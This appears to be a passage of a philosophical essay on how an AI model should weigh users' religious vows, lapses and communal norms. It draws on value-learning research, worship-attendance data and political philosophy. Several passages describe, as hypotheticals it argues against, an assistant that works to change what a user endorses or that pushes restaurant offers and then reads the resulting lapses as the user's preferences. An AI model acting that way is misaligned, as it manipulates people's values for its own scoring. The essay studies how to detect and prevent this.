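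Changing religion is common in some countries and rare in others. The Pew Research Center's *Around the World, Many People Are Leaving Their Childhood Religions* (2025) reports surveys in 36 countries. Half of adults in South Korea had left their childhood religion, as had 36% in the Netherlands, 28% in the United States and 21% in Brazil. In India, Israel, Nigeria and Thailand, at least 95% of adults still belonged to the one they were raised in. Most of the switching was to no religion.

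These figures measure religious affiliation, not endorsement, and they miss changes within a religion. A Thai man who ordains in July and disrobes in October counts as a Buddhist throughout. The figures also cover decades, so they are little help in judging whether someone on day 40 of a retreat still endorses it, and people leave retreats much more readily than religions. They are more relevant to instructions meant to last. An assistant that assumed South Koreans still held their childhood religions would be wrong about half of them, and one that treated a vow made at twenty as permanent could make a similar mistake.

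### Rules an assistant could follow

A waiting period is the simplest rule. When the man asks for dinner at six, the assistant reminds him of his instruction and says it will ask again after breakfast. If he still wants to end the fast, it orders dinner that evening and on later evenings without further argument.

If he waits, he misses one dinner. Refusing him tonight loses him 2 points if his change of mind is real, but prevents a loss of 5 if it is only a mood and his real weight is still 0.9. Ordering at once therefore has the higher expected score only if the assistant is more than five sevenths (about 71%) sure that the change is real. It should be willing to delay on these grounds only because he asked it to refuse him. If someone had only mentioned that he was on a retreat, the assistant should remind him and then order the dinner.

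The wait should be longer when a mistake would be harder to undo. One night is enough for a meal, but a man who decides during a retreat to give away his savings might want his assistant to wait several months before helping with the transfer. The rule also needs exceptions. If someone who is fasting feels faint or has a medical condition that makes fasting dangerous, the assistant should help them get food immediately.

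Waiting has two weaknesses. Some moods last longer than a night, and grief or exhaustion on a long retreat may last for weeks. The designer also picks the length of the wait, and so partly decides how hard it is to leave.

Letting the man set the terms avoids the second weakness. On day 1 the assistant can ask him what should count as a change of mind, whether anyone else should have a say, and what to do if he is ill. He might tell the assistant to ignore anything he says after five in the afternoon, but to treat the fast as over if he says so two mornings in a row. When he asks for dinner on day 40, the assistant applies a procedure he chose. This also eases the difficulty Beck raised, because his earlier self set terms for leaving without trying to bind his later self for good.

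But people are bad at predicting what they will want, and someone full of enthusiasm on day 1 may ask for no exit. The assistant shouldn't agree to that. Even a Buddhist monk can disrobe, and an assistant has less standing than a monastery to keep anyone to a vow. The assistant could offer the person the longest wait it considers safe and explain that it will do as they ask once the wait is over. If they want something stricter, they can hand their phone to a friend.

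Neither of these rules helps if the assistant is changing what the man endorses. It could wait overnight, ask politely in the morning, and spend the rest of the day trying to change his mind. So it also needs a rule against trying to influence his endorsement, whether towards renunciation or away from it. A complete ban on influence would be impossible to keep, because an honest answer to a question about craving may change his mind, and so may refusing him dinner on day 40. But a designer can remove the assistant's reward for changing his mind.

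The assistant could score its plans by the weight a person had before it started planning, and update that weight only for changes it didn't set out to cause. It would then have no incentive to convert the householder, because it would still score the next ten days by his original standard, and by that standard he would rather have had his dinners. The figures of 48 and 30 would no longer apply. But this method is close to initial reward and natural shifts reward, so it can lock in an old view if the assistant misjudges what caused a change. The assistant can also still change someone by accident, as it did Derek.

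Developers would therefore have to check the results as well. They could compare how often an assistant's users take up or abandon a tradition with how often similar people who don't use the assistant do so. Suppose 3% of its users took up renunciation in a year, against 1% of the comparison group. The assistant might be manipulating people, or people already drawn to renunciation might prefer that assistant. A randomised trial that gave some volunteers the assistant a year before others would help separate the two explanations. If the gap remained, the developer should find out what the assistant was telling people, even if every convert was happy.

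## When people endorse a tradition but do not live by it

Helen tells her assistant that her faith requires her to fast from dawn to sunset forty days a year. Last year she ordered lunch on thirty of those days. Unlike the man on retreat, she doesn't seem to have changed her mind, because she said the same thing about the fast in December as in January. The assistant should give the fast a lot of weight in decisions it makes for her if it goes by what she says, but very little if it goes by what she did.

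### Five explanations for the same lunch

Helen may eat even though she believes she ought to fast, which philosophers call weakness of will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* recounts that Plato's Socrates thought this was impossible, because nobody who believes a better course is open to them carries on with a worse one. On his view, Helen must think eating is the better choice, at least when she eats, a claim that most people who have broken a diet will find hard to accept.

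In an interview with Richard Marshall, the philosopher Agnes Callard describes the usual reply to Socrates, that weak-willed people act on a reason they have already judged to be the weaker one. Callard thinks this counts the reason twice. Helen took the pleasure of lunch into account when she concluded that she should fast, so she can't use it again as her reason to eat. Callard instead thinks Helen sees the day from two points of view and can't add the reasons from one to the reasons from the other. One of these points of view is usually left over from childhood, when immediate pleasure decided everything people did.

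If that is right, Helen never worked out a total before ordering, so nobody can calculate from her orders what weight she gives the fast. The assistant can still use a weighted sum for its own choices, but it has to get the weight from somewhere else. If Helen is weak-willed, she still endorses the fast, so the assistant should keep giving it a high weight. The best evidence for this explanation would be unprompted regret, or steps she takes against temptation, such as leaving her bank card at home on fast days.

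Alternatively, Helen may not yet see what is good about fasting but be trying to. Callard calls this aspiration, which means working to care about something new whose value one grasps only in part. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, retells Callard's example of two students in a music class. One wants only a good grade. The other also wants a good grade, but she would turn down any way of getting it that didn't help her appreciate music for its own sake. She may promise herself chocolate for sitting through a symphony, which a music lover wouldn't need to do. Callard says such a student acts on a "proleptic" reason, which appeals partly to the person she is now and partly to the person she is trying to become.

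The example suggests asking Helen whether she would be satisfied if her family believed that she fasted and never mentioned it again. The student who wants only the grade would accept the equivalent, but an aspirant would feel that she had missed the point. Callard also lists things aspirants do, such as taking classes, finding mentors, and repeating an exercise until they get it right without knowing in advance what "right" is. Ten fasts out of forty could be a reasonable record for a learner, especially if she kept only four the year before.

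Katsafanas doubts Callard's claim that aspiration needs a special kind of reason. He used to hate running but wanted to enjoy it. He kept going because he liked being outdoors and clearing his mind, and eventually he loved running itself. He thinks ordinary desires explain all of this. The dispute makes little difference to an assistant, because both agree that people work at acquiring new values.

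Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's “Aspiration”*, argues that aspiring and pretending are hard to tell apart, even for the person doing it. Someone new to yoga may not know whether she feels relaxed or is only telling herself so, and she may be there because people are supposed to like yoga. Another review, *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, objects that Callard's aspirants have only an intellectual respect for their pursuits and no real desire to engage in them. If many aspirants are like that, they will sound much like people who speak respectfully of a fast they don't intend to keep.

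Callard also holds that nobody can aspire to something bad, because aspiring is a way of learning what is valuable. An assistant that adopted this condition would have to decide whether fasting is good before treating Helen as an aspirant. The proposal was meant to spare it that decision, so it should drop the condition. As an aspirant, Helen has only partly accepted the standard, so it seems right for the assistant to give the standard moderate weight and to help her more with learning about the fast than with enforcing it.

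Helen may also belong to her religion only in name. When she says "My faith requires a fast," she may just be describing the religion's rules, as a club member might say that his club requires a tie. In that case, she probably won't prepare for fast days or regret eating on them, and she will be puzzled if asked why she ate. The AI should then give the tradition close to zero weight in her case.

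She may instead think she has a good reason to eat on those particular days. Perhaps she drives a delivery van and believes that people may eat during the fast if their work would be dangerous without food. Her thirty lunches would then fall on working days and her ten fasts at weekends. The assistant should keep giving the tradition a high weight for her, but treat working-day lunches as allowed. If it lowered the weight instead, it would wrongly start suggesting restaurants on Saturdays. Such an exception can be self-serving, but it is more credible if she described it before she was hungry and would allow it to other people in the same job.

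Finally, Helen may present herself as more devout than she is. She might speak strictly about the fast on the family's shared account but treat it as optional on her own phone. The assistant should then go by what she says in private and not reveal the difference to her family. People overstate their observance for many reasons, including pressure from fellow members.

These explanations can overlap. An aspiring Helen may also be weak-willed, and she may exaggerate to her mother as well.

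### Why her lunches cannot settle it

Suppose Helen would order lunch on about three fast days in four whether she is weak-willed or a nominal member. Each lunch is then equally likely under both explanations, so by Bayes' rule even ten more years of lunches would not change their relative probability. Now suppose she deletes the delivery app on the evening before a fast, which a weak-willed person is 15 times as likely to do as a nominal member. If the assistant had thought the two explanations equally likely, it should now favour weakness of will by 15 to 1.

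*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), was an early attempt to build this sort of reasoning into value learning. They point out that someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit will mislead a system that treats every departure from the best choice as random error. The system may predict the person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

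Their model allows for false beliefs and for temptation. It represents temptation by hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of an outcome by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* measures impatience. Suppose Helen assigns a value of 4 to lunch at noon and 6 to completing a fast at six in the evening, and *k* is 1 per hour. At eight the evening before, lunch is 16 hours away and worth 4/17, or about 0.24, while the completed fast is 22 hours away and worth 6/23, or about 0.26, so she plans to fast. Her preference switches at one in the morning. By noon, lunch is worth 4 and the fast only 6/7, or about 0.86, so she eats.

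Evans and colleagues distinguish people who don't foresee this switch from people who do. In their example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and gives in. Beth has similar tastes but expects to give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Beth's detour makes little sense unless she prefers the café, and Helen's deleted app is evidence of the same kind.

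They then gave the model three trips by one person, two of which ended at the doughnut shop and one at the café. A model without temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. When they showed the same trips to 50 people, 54% thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. That is compatible with an even split, so it only weakly supports the claim that people allow for temptation when they judge what someone prefers. But it is evidence against the idea that people simply equate what someone chooses most often with what they value most.

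People's explanations depended a good deal on what they knew about the person's past choices. In another experiment, 120 people saw the person go to the café twice, then rated explanations of a third trip. They gave the highest ratings to those that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Other participants, who saw a trip with no history and wrote their own explanations, more often suggested that the person didn't know about a closer shop or just liked the one where they ended up. An observer who knew nothing about Helen's faith would likewise explain her lunches by hunger.

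These experiments compared the model with onlookers' opinions about an imaginary person, so they couldn't show that it identifies what someone really values. The model also assumes that the evening view is the true one and the noon view is the distortion. That is plausible for doughnuts but less obvious for Helen, who may realize at noon that she has never believed in the fast.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that every method of this kind needs some such assumption. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into conduct. An observer sees only the conduct. They prove that any reward function fits any conduct, because one can always choose a planner that produces that conduct regardless of the reward.

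So at least three strange explanations fit Helen's year perfectly. She might have wanted exactly those thirty lunches and ten fasts. She might have wanted the opposite on all forty days and chosen wrongly. Or she might want nothing and act out of fixed habit. Watching her for longer can't help, because the result already assumes an observer who knows what she would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation would not rule out the strange ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. A program that already contains Helen's conduct needs only a few more lines to produce any of the three. A sensible account of her wants and weaknesses has to specify how strong each weakness is and when it operates, so it is probably longer. They argue for this last step informally and call it a conjecture,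 and they admit that program length depends on the programming language. But they also prove that simplicity can't separate a reasonable account from its exact reverse, in which both the wants and the planner are inverted. That proof assumes only that the language can express a few basic operations briefly.

Whatever policy an assistant follows for Helen, some reward function that fits her behavior makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst policy it could have chosen.

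Asking Helen doesn't avoid the theorem either, since what she says is also conduct. An assistant that believes her assumes that people usually mean what they say about their values when calm. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind "normative" because no amount of observation can establish them. People rely on them whenever they judge a friend to be weak-willed rather than hypocritical, and they often agree in these judgments. An assistant can reasonably make the same assumptions, provided its developers state them openly. It should treat them as tentative, though, because people's reports of their own values can change with details as trivial as the order of the questions.

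Later work has reduced how much a designer must assume. Armstrong and Mindermann mention one method that covers biases in how people break plans into stages, and another that starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit someone who makes systematic mistakes. These methods could help an assistant learn how temptation affects Helen without fixing the formula in advance, but the assistant can't use them to determine whether lunch is a temptation or her considered choice.

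### How far people's reports of their practice can be trusted

Helen told the assistant what her faith requires, which is different from saying that she fasts. People often misreport their own religious practice. Religion News Service's *How many Mormons are actually in church every week in the US* (2024) describes a 1990s study that used churches' attendance records and counted cars in parking lots. The study found that about half of the Christians who called themselves weekly attenders probably weren't.

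Pope (2024) has since compared survey answers with phone location data in a working paper, *Religious Worship Attendance in America*. He followed about 2.1 million American phones from April 2019 to February 2020 and counted visits to places of worship on each religion's main day of worship. In surveys, 22% of Americans say they attend weekly. Pope found that 5% did, even though he counted anyone who went in at least 36 of the 47 weeks. If everyone who attends that often also reports attending weekly, fewer than a quarter of self-described weekly attenders meet his definition.

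The gap reverses for people who attend rarely. Only 46% of people say they go at least once a year, but phone data put the figure at 73%. Pope suggests that funerals and other events, which the survey told people to leave out, may explain part of this. So conduct can exaggerate devotion as well as reveal a lack of it. For example, some of Helen's ten fasts may have been days when she wasn't hungry.

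The phone data also have problems. Lyman Stone, a demographer, objected that people leave their phones at home when they worship and that coverage inside church buildings may be poor. Orthodox Jews, who don't use phones on the Sabbath, hardly appear in the data. The same method undercounted attendance at professional basketball games by about 30%. In his reply, *Response from Devin Pope, on religious attendance* (2024), Pope accepts these limits but thinks surveys have serious ones too. He cites his own survey of about 5,000 people, in which 87% of regular worshippers said they always or almost always take their phones with them.

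His figure of 5% is probably somewhat low. A government survey that asks people how they spent the previous day puts attendance on a typical Sunday at 19%, while his estimate of 45 million worshippers in a typical week comes to about 14% of the population. But even when he included visits on any day of the week, and trips to church preschools, only 9% of people qualified as weekly attenders. A large gap between reported and measured attendance would remain even after fairly big corrections.

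An assistant should therefore treat "I keep the fast" as weak evidence that someone keeps it. The figures don't show why people overstate their attendance, or how many of those who stay at home still think they ought to go. The measured rates also differ between religions, with about one in seven of the people Pope classed as Latter-day Saints attending weekly, compared with about one in fifty of those he classed as Catholics. An assistant that used such rates to decide how much weight to give the tradition in Helen's case would judge her by the habits of others in her religion, when it could ask her.

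### What people would ideally want

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment to test what happens when a system serves people's ideals instead of their inclinations. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, they showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles and asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they "actually" wanted to read each article and how much they would "ideally" want to. They then trained models on the answers to predict both ratings for ten of the articles from a person's reactions to the other 42.

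In the main study, 6,488 new participants reacted to the 42 posts and then received one recommended article. Some got the article the models predicted they would actually most want to read, some got the one the models predicted they would ideally most want to read, and a control group got a random article. The main comparison covered the 2,504 people whose actual and ideal recommendations differed. For example, the ideal recommendation was more likely to be an article on personal finance, while the actual one was more likely to be a story about a paternity scandal.

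People chose the recommended article less often when it matched their ideals (40% against 52%). They also enjoyed it less (3.52 against 4.02 on a seven-point scale). But they felt more strongly that reading it had made them better off (3.91 against 3.20) and that their time had been well spent. On average they offered to pay about a fifth more for the service. The data supported 10 of the 11 predictions the researchers had registered in advance.

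This is good evidence that what people click on can differ from what they think is good for them. But it covers only one article per person, and people rated the benefits straight after reading. Someone who has just read about pensions may say it did her good because that is the respectable answer. The study didn't check whether anyone saved more money afterwards.

An ideal preference also differs from endorsement. The question about ideals is about what people wish they wanted, so it comes closer to measuring second-order desires. Such a wish can come from social pressure, as in Thomason's example of a person who feels she ought to want kale and not doughnuts. Helen could also wish that her faith had no fast and still accept that the fast binds her. She would then have a low ideal preference for fasting but strongly endorse it. A person who would "ideally" eat less may have a high ideal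 preference without having any tradition to endorse.

Small religious groups face a further problem. The models in the experiment learned from other people's answers, so they predict similar ideals for people who react alike to the same posts. If Helen's choices resemble those of people who are dieting, a system built this way may recommend a low-calorie lunch on a fast day.

Khambatta and colleagues also suggest letting users say how often they want to see each kind of content, even if that doesn't match what they click on. This fits the proposal better than predicting their ideals does. Helen could tell the assistant to hide restaurant offers on fast days, and it would do so even if she had eaten lunch on the last fast day.

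### How to answer the lunch order

At noon on the next fast day, Helen asks the assistant to order her a sandwich. The simplest response is to order it without comment. This is right if she is a nominal member, has a justified exception, or has overstated her devotion. If she is weak-willed or aspiring, the assistant has missed a chance to help, but it has treated her no worse than someone selling sandwiches would.

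The assistant could instead order the sandwich and remind her of the fast. A weak-willed Helen might welcome one reminder, but thirty a year would annoy almost anyone. By reminding a van driver who has a justified exception, the assistant would also imply that she was doing something wrong, and a reminder on a screen at work could reveal her religion to her colleagues. Noon is also a bad time for a reminder, because in the discounting example Helen preferred the fast only until one in the morning. A private message the evening before would have a better chance of helping.

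Asking once is a better general policy than either of these. On an ordinary afternoon, the assistant could say that it knows about the fast days and ask whether she would like it to mention them, keep quiet, or do something else. She can answer without explaining herself. The assistant can then follow her answer and doesn't need to find out which of the five explanations is true.

Asking is more clearly useful when the assistant has to act without an order. Suppose Helen asks it to take over her weekday lunches and doesn't mention the fast. The table below uses the earlier scores for lunch, +4 on the desire model and −6 on the renouncing model, but the −6 becomes 0 if lunch is a justified exception to the fast. The probabilities and weights are invented.

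| Explanation | Probability | Weight on the fast | Total for lunch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness of will | 0.30 | 0.80 | −4.0 |
| Aspiration | 0.20 | 0.50 | −1.0 |
| Nominal affiliation | 0.25 | 0.05 | +3.5 |
| Justified exception | 0.15 | 0.80 | +0.8 |
| Overstatement | 0.10 | 0.10 | +3.0 |

Multiplying each total by its probability and adding the results gives about −0.1, so an assistant that couldn't ask would narrowly decide against lunch, with an even chance of being wrong. If it knew which explanation was true, it would order lunch in the last three cases and not in the first two, and its expected score would be about +1.3 per fast day. One question would settle the matter for forty days, which is worth far more than the few seconds she would spend answering. Asking again the next week would therefore add little, unless something has changed.

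Helen's answer may be wrong. If she exaggerates her devotion when talking to her family, she may do the same with the assistant and ask for reminders she doesn't want. This does little harm if she can switch them off as easily as she switched them on. She shouldn't have to explain why, because having to explain would give her a motive to keep up the pretence.

The assistant may refuse Helen the sandwich only if she asked it to beforehand. Such a request would resemble Beth's detour, and it would be strong evidence that Helen wants protection from her own choices at noon. As on the retreat, she must be able to withdraw the instruction, and the assistant must help her to eat if she feels ill. Without such a request, the assistant may not hold her to the fast, even if it is certain that she is weak-willed.

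### Against policing her

An assistant that enforced the fast would often enforce it against someone with good reason to eat. A pregnant woman, a person with diabetes, or someone recovering from an eating disorder may not want to explain their condition to software before ordering lunch. The assistant sees the order, but its records may not include the facts that would excuse it.

Policing would also penalise honesty. Helen told the assistant about her faith, while a colleague of the same religion said nothing. If the assistant questions Helen's lunch order but not her colleague's, she will learn to keep her religion to herself. The assistant would then have less information about what its users endorse, and those who still talked about their faith would disproportionately be people who never lapse or who like to appear that way.

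A believer may also have religious reasons to object to an assistant enforcing her fast. She may think that a fast has value only if she chooses it each time, or that her lapses are between her and God. If an assistant blocked her lunches for forty days, she might not consider that she had fasted. Other believers welcome outside discipline, as a friar does when he vows obedience. The assistant can't assume either attitude, and it would need her permission before enforcing the fast.

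### Against treating every lapse as her true preference

The opposite policy is to give Helen's endorsement less weight each time she eats, on the theory that people's actions show what they really want. Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that this theory is an assumption about her planner. In the experiment on news articles, the theory would also have led a system to prefer the recommendations that people chose more often but judged less beneficial.

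Treating lapses as evidence against endorsement would be especially unfair to demanding traditions. Someone whose religion asks for one fast a year can easily keep it, but someone whose religion asks for forty will probably miss a few, and her tradition would then count for less simply because it asks more of her. The Theravada code expects monks to break rules and provides confession for when they do. A system that took each offence as evidence that the monk doesn't endorse the code would give weight only to people who never break their rules and people whose rules are easy to keep.

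Treating lapses as preferences can also produce more lapses. Suppose the assistant reads Helen's first few lunches as a sign that she doesn't care about the fast, and begins to show her restaurant offers at half past eleven on fast days. She eats more often, and the assistant becomes more confident that it was right. By the end of the year it may have a record of thirty lunches, ten of which she would not have ordered without the offers. To avoid this, it should not count any lapse that followed its own suggestion as evidence of her preferences.

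The assistant should still take her lapses into account. If she eats on all forty days, makes no preparations, never mentions regret, and chooses "keep quiet" when the assistant asks, by far the most likely explanation is that she belongs to the tradition in name only, and the assistant should stop considering the fast when it plans for her. But if she still asks every year for a reminder the evening before, the assistant should keep sending it, even if she eats on all forty days.

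## When members of a community disagree about its norms

Six people share a house with one kitchen and let an assistant plan the meals and control the cooker. The house has a rule against evening meals. Four residents endorse it, so the assistant gives renunciation a weight of 0.9 for each of them. The fifth is torn (0.4), and the sixth rejects the rule (0). An evening meal scores +4 for desire and −6 for renunciation, as before, so its weighted total is −5 for each of the four, 0 for the torn resident and +4 for the dissenter.

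If the assistant can serve people separately, these figures are enough to decide what it should do. It cooks for the dissenter, which scores +4, cooks nothing for the four, and asks the torn resident what she wants, because her total is a tie. Serving everyone would score −16, and there is no reason to do it.

Suppose instead that one switch controls the gas, so the kitchen must be open or shut for everyone. An assistant that treats opening it as serving all six compares −16 with 0 and keeps it shut. The dissenter goes to bed hungry because of a rule that has no weight in his case. Even a single housemate who endorsed the rule could keep the kitchen shut, since −5 outweighs +4. A weight of 0 prevented the rule from being imposed on him when the assistant was deciding for one person, but it no longer does once the assistant adds his housemates' scores to his.

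### What the four lose when someone else eats

The figure of −16 is wrong for an open kitchen, though, because opening it doesn't make anyone eat. The four score −5 each only if they break their fast. If they all keep it, opening the kitchen scores 0 for them and +4 for the dissenter, so the assistant should turn on the gas.

The smell of frying onions may tempt them. If each of the four would give in on a share *p* of evenings, they can expect to lose 20*p* between them, so adding up the losses favours shutting the kitchen once *p* is above 0.2. Giving in is a real loss by their own standard, but the result still depends on how many people are on each side. In a house with forty people keeping the fast, the dissenter would lose his dinner if each of them gave in on just over 2% of evenings.

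An assistant could compare individual losses instead of adding them. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon defends a similar view, on which a principle must be justifiable to each person separately and small complaints don't generally combine into a large one. If *p* is 0.3, each of the four expects to lose 1.5 if the kitchen opens, and the dissenter would lose 4 if it stays shut. The kitchen therefore opens, although the sum (−6 + 4) favours shutting it. This fits the argument from respect, which also requires a justification from each person's own point of view. The comparison won't always favour the dissenter. If *p* were 0.9, each of the four would expect to lose 4.5, so the kitchen would stay shut.

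The four may also object to his eating even if it never tempts them. A resident who says "no evening meals" could mean that she won't eat in the evening, or that nobody in the house should. To find out which she means, the assistant could ask whether she would mind if the dissenter cooked while she was away for a week. If she wouldn't, an extractor fan to clear the cooking smells may be all she needs. If she would, the assistant can't give her what she endorses without imposing it on him.

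Haybron and Tiberius, who want policy to promote what people see as good for them, discuss a man called Fred, whose good includes living under a shared religion. If Fred's neighbours stop practising it, he is worse off by his own standard, even if he goes on praying as before. An assistant that ignored this would misunderstand him. But the benefit to Fred doesn't entitle anyone to make his neighbours practise the religion. A neighbour who has left it has her own standard, and making her live by his would be hard to justify from her point of view.

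Ronald Dworkin had a more general worry about counting preferences like Fred's. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguished personal preferences, about what a person gets, from external preferences, about what other people get. Suppose a town is choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre, and many people who don't swim prefer the pool because they admire athletes. Dworkin thought counting their preferences would be double counting, because each swimmer would have somebody else's preference on their side as well as their own. In the kitchen, the dissenter has a preference about his own dinner, while his housemates have preferences about his dinner as well as theirs.

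H. L. A. Hart replied that including the non-swimmer's preference for the pool counts nobody twice, since the preference is her own. He seems right. The better objection to including such preferences is that a resident's endorsement gives the rule no authority over what the dissenter eats, just as the father's endorsement of the fast gave it no authority over what his daughter ate.

Dworkin also saw that the two kinds of preference can be hard to separate. A white student's preference for white classmates is about his own surroundings, but it may depend on contempt for black people. Fred's wish to live among believers is about his own surroundings too, and it needn't involve contempt for anyone.

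Some practices exist only if everyone takes part. If one man on a silent retreat talks on the phone, the others lose the silence even if they stay quiet themselves. An assistant that disregarded every preference about other people's conduct would make silent retreats impossible. The retreat's rule is fair to the man because he signed up for it. Likewise, if the dissenter moved into a house that advertised its rule, he has some obligation to follow it even though he rejects it. He has much less if his housemates adopted it after he moved in. So when the kitchen must be open or shut for everyone, the assistant needs to know what the residents agreed to, which it can't work out from their weights.

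### Who can speak for a community

Developers who want religious guidance have mostly gone to leaders and scholars. The Associated Press's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026) describes a roundtable in New York where companies including Anthropic and OpenAI met representatives of religious bodies such as The Sikh Coalition and the Greek Orthodox Archdiocese of America. One of the initiative's partners hopes it will eventually produce principles for companies to follow. Leaders know their traditions well, and a friar who has vowed obedience has authorised his superior to speak for him. But most believers have made no such vow, and a leader may benefit from presenting the community as more united than it is.

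A designer who consults the texts instead will find that qualified readers disagree about them. *SAHM* (2026), a collection of test questions on Islamic finance, records significant dispute between schools of Islamic law on 14.4% of its questions, and on 22% of those about zakat, the alms that Islam requires. A devout man who asks how much of his savings he must give away could therefore get different answers from equally respected authorities. Texts also matter more in some religions than in others. The anthropologist Webb Keane, quoted in The Korea Times' *Tech companies turn to religion to make AI moral* (2026), associates the idea of religion as a rule book with scriptural religions, mainly the Abrahamic ones.

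A language model that gives a single answer to a disputed question has to follow one of the schools. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested which school models follow when nobody specifies one. It gave 26 models 800 questions, each with four valid answers, one for each of the main Sunni schools. A model without a leaning would choose each school about a quarter of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash came close to that.

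Other models leaned in different directions, but only Claude Opus 4.5's leaning was statistically significant after correcting for 26 tests. Abdelaal and colleagues also report that GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali school's answer 35.6% of the time. That figure is doubtful, because so large a skew over 800 questions should also have been significant. A follower of the Maliki school needs an assistant that asks which school he follows, because even a model with no leaning would give him answers from other schools three quarters of the time.

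Models may also make a tradition sound milder than some of its members think it is. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) found that AI answers about music differed in their rulings but converged on a moderate, educational framing. Someone who has given up music because she believes God forbids it may find such an answer too lenient to be useful.

Following the majority or an average gives the worst result in the kitchen case. The Korea Times reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. An average has the same fault as a common weight for the monk and the householder. The average in the house is about 0.67, so an assistant that applied it to each resident would refuse the dissenter his dinner even if it could cook for him separately. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and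 the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) similarly argues that training models on average preferences erases legitimate differences between individuals and groups.

Under the proposal, each member decides whether a norm governs decisions made for them. Leaders and texts are still the best sources on what the norm requires. The assistant can ask an abbot whether the fast allows fruit juice, and ask a resident whether she is keeping the fast. It should ask her privately, because otherwise she may give the answer her housemates expect, like Helen on her family's shared account.

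### Restricting members and protecting the group

Political philosophers have debated a similar question, which is how much power states should let communities have over their members. Will Kymlicka, in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), distinguishes "internal restrictions" from "external protections". A group seeks internal restrictions on its own members to stop dissent from weakening it. His examples include a Pueblo community in the United States that denied housing benefits to members who had become Protestants. A group seeks external protections to limit the effect of outsiders' decisions, as when an Indigenous community restricts non-members' ability to buy its land. Kymlicka thinks liberals should support external protections that make groups more equal, and reject restrictions on members' freedom to question and revise their traditions.

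Many requests a community might make to an assistant fit this distinction. If the house asks a delivery company to stop sending offers at six in the evening, it wants protection from outsiders. If the four ask the assistant to tell them whenever the dissenter orders a pizza, they want power over a member, and the assistant should refuse. The first request is harder to judge because the dissenter might like the offers. Kymlicka recognises a similar side effect of holding land in common, which protects it from outside buyers but prevents members from borrowing against it. An assistant can often avoid the problem by stopping the offers only for residents who object to them.

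Susan Moller Okin, in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997), argued that defenders of group rights pay too little attention to differences of power within groups, and above all to family life. Many cultural norms concern marriage, sex, children and housework, so much of the burden of preserving them falls on women, while the people who speak for the group are mostly older men. She thought Kymlicka's test would miss much of this, because a group can respect women's formal liberties and still teach girls at home that they matter less. She wanted women, especially young women, to participate fully in any negotiation over a group's rights.

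In his response, Kymlicka largely agreed and accepted that internal restrictions include those that operate in private. Azizah al-Hibri objected that Okin judged other women's religions from outside, without taking seriously how believers interpret them. Her objection matters for an assistant that might otherwise assume that any woman who accepts a strict norm must be its victim. But it also supports Okin's demand to include women, since an assistant can learn how a woman interprets her religion only by asking her.

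Suppose a family fasts all day and eats a large meal at sunset. The father asks an assistant to plan an elaborate menu and says the whole family endorses the fast, which may be true. His wife spends the afternoon cooking for eight people while she is hungry. She may endorse the fast wholeheartedly and still think someone else should cook. An assistant that relied only on the father's account would plan the menu he asked for, but if it also asked her, it might suggest something easier to make, such as soup.

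Chandran Kukathas would leave communities largely alone. In *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992) and *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he treats them as associations whose authority depends on their members' willingness to stay. He thinks a community may impose illiberal rules even on members who object, provided they are free to leave. He adds that this freedom means little without a wider society willing to take them in.

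Critics reply that leaving can be too hard for this freedom to protect anyone. Kymlicka doubted that people have much freedom to leave a community that has kept them from education and knowledge of the outside world. Okin later argued that girls often have even less, because some communities educate them less than boys and marry them off early. Property can also make leaving harder. Hutterites, a Christian group that lives in farming colonies, own everything in common. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada refused a share of a colony's assets to members expelled after joining another church.

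Kukathas answers that people can be free to leave even if they would lose a great deal by leaving, and that a state strong enough to correct every community would be more dangerous than the communities. The second point also applies to some extent to an assistant, since a company that used its product to reform its customers' religions would have similar power. But an assistant can make leaving easier without reforming the community. It can help the dissenter look for a room, or show a wife how to open a bank account, without telling anyone else in the house. Kukathas requires little of communities, but his view makes this kind of confidential help very important.

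Giving dissenters only the option to leave would still be a poor rule for the kitchen. A housemate would have to move out whenever the others adopted a rule he disagreed with, even if a cheap hotplate in his room would have satisfied everybody.

### Children and *Wisconsin v. Yoder*

Children haven't agreed to join a community and usually can't leave it. The best-known legal case about their position is *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1972. Wisconsin required children to attend school until age sixteen. Three fathers, two of them Old Order Amish and the third from a related Amish Mennonite church, kept their fourteen- and fifteen-year-old children out of school after the eighth grade. The state prosecuted the fathers, and the trial court fined them five dollars each.

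The fathers said that high school would endanger their own salvation and their children's. They objected to its emphasis on competition and worldly success, which conflicts with the Amish ideal of a simple life apart from the world. The Supreme Court ruled that the constitutional right to free exercise of religion protected them. It accepted that the state has a strong interest in education, but found that one or two more years of school would add little for these children, because the Amish trained them for adult work at home and had long supported themselves as a community.

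The Court limited its ruling to religious convictions. It said the Amish would have had no such claim if they had rejected modern values on personal and philosophical grounds, as Henry David Thoreau did. A court may need this limit to keep people from opting out of any law they reject, but an assistant doesn't. The proposal would treat a convinced Stoic's renunciation like a monk's.

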